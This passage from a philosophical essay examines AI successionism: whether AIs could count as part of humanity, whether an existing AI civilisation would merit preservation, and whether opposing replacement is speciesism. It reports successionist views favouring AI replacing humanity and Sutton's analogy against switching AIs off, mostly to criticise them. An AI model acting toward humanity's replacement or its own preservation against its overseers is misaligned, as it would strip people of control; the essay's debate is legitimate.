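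In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli approaches the question by asking what sort of thing each of us is. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism, while according to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self, which lasts through time because of connections between mental states such as memories and plans.

On animalism, a non-biological AI cannot be one of us. Sauchelli considers extending the view to species that evolve from ours, but their members would still have to be organisms. On the psychological approach, an AI could be one of us if consciousness needs only the right functional organisation, and then we might not have gone extinct even if only AIs were left. If consciousness needs living tissue, an ordinary computer is excluded. Sauchelli does not choose between the theories, but he doubts that current AI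 systems qualify, because he is not convinced that a digital system could have our kind of consciousness.

Sauchelli adds that people who expect to survive as uploads should not define existential risk as a threat to biological organisms. Uploading raised the same problem for Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity.

However, the right sort of mind cannot be enough to make an AI one of us. Conscious Martians with memories and plans would not be part of humanity, and a baby born tomorrow will be one of us without having anyone else's memories. Psychological continuity may explain how one person lasts from year to year, but it does not explain how a new member joins humanity. Babies join by birth, and people join families by adoption or marriage. An AI would need a similar connection, perhaps through a long life among human beings.

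How the AIs joined would also matter. All Souls might survive the retirement of its last human fellow if it had elected AI fellows one at a time, every few years, and each had learned the college's customs from its colleagues. But if it elected a hundred AIs at once and dismissed everyone else, the old college probably wouldn't survive.

### Once the AI exists

Cohen's view would oppose our replacement by an AI civilisation but defend that civilisation once it existed. People often change their attitude in this way, so the combination is less suspicious than it may seem. A couple may have good reasons not to have a third child, but if they have one anyway, they would not give the child up.

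A more serious difficulty arises when humanity and the AI civilisation both exist. Suppose that each is worth 1,000 and only one can survive. Both have a premium because both exist, and if the premiums are equal, Cohen's reason no longer favours humanity. We could still choose humanity out of love or loyalty, but an impartial observer could not. Humanity's long history might count for such an observer, though an heir could claim part of it too. So even the smallest premium protects humanity from an AI of equal value that nobody has built yet, but not from one that already exists. A conservative therefore has a reason to think carefully before creating a civilisation that might compete with ours.

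Other versions of conservatism would treat a new AI civilisation differently. On Scheffler's version, our reasons to keep it would come from our attachment to it, which would take time to develop. On Nebel's, a conscious AI worth caring about for its own sake would have a claim to be preserved as soon as it existed, if continuing to exist would be good for it.

Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. If AI systems do come to have lives of their own, he will have a point about turning off the ones that exist. But the comparison does not support replacing humanity, since parents do not expect to die out because they have had a child.

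### The charge of prejudice

Larry Page accused Musk of speciesism for not wanting digital minds to take over. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that the lasting home of moral value would not be "opposable thumbs". Both assume that people who want to keep humanity must think human biology is special.

Cohen's argument doesn't depend on favouring human beings, since it would equally protect an AI civilisation that had come first. The loyalty to humanity that Williams defends does favour them, but someone can have that loyalty without denying that a conscious AI's suffering matters as much as ours.

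Declining to create a successor is also different from mistreating one. A couple who decide not to have another child are not prejudiced against the child they might have had, because that child does not exist. The charge of prejudice becomes much more serious once conscious AIs exist. If people ignored such an AI's pain, or shut it down for a trivial reason, simply because it was not human, they would be wronging someone who exists.

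Successionists can say that our attachment to humanity is only status quo bias or tribal feeling. The post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a similar explanation of successionism. It suggests that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that ideologies presenting our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable are likely to spread because they relieve the pain. Both explanations may be partly true, but a belief can be correct even if people hold it out of bias or for comfort.

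People could test whether they are prejudiced against machines by imagining the proposed successors as living aliens, equal to the AI in every other way. If they would welcome the aliens but not the AI, they object to the silicon. Panickssery would probably pass this test, since she can imagine accepting uploaded descendants but does not want the llamas to take over.
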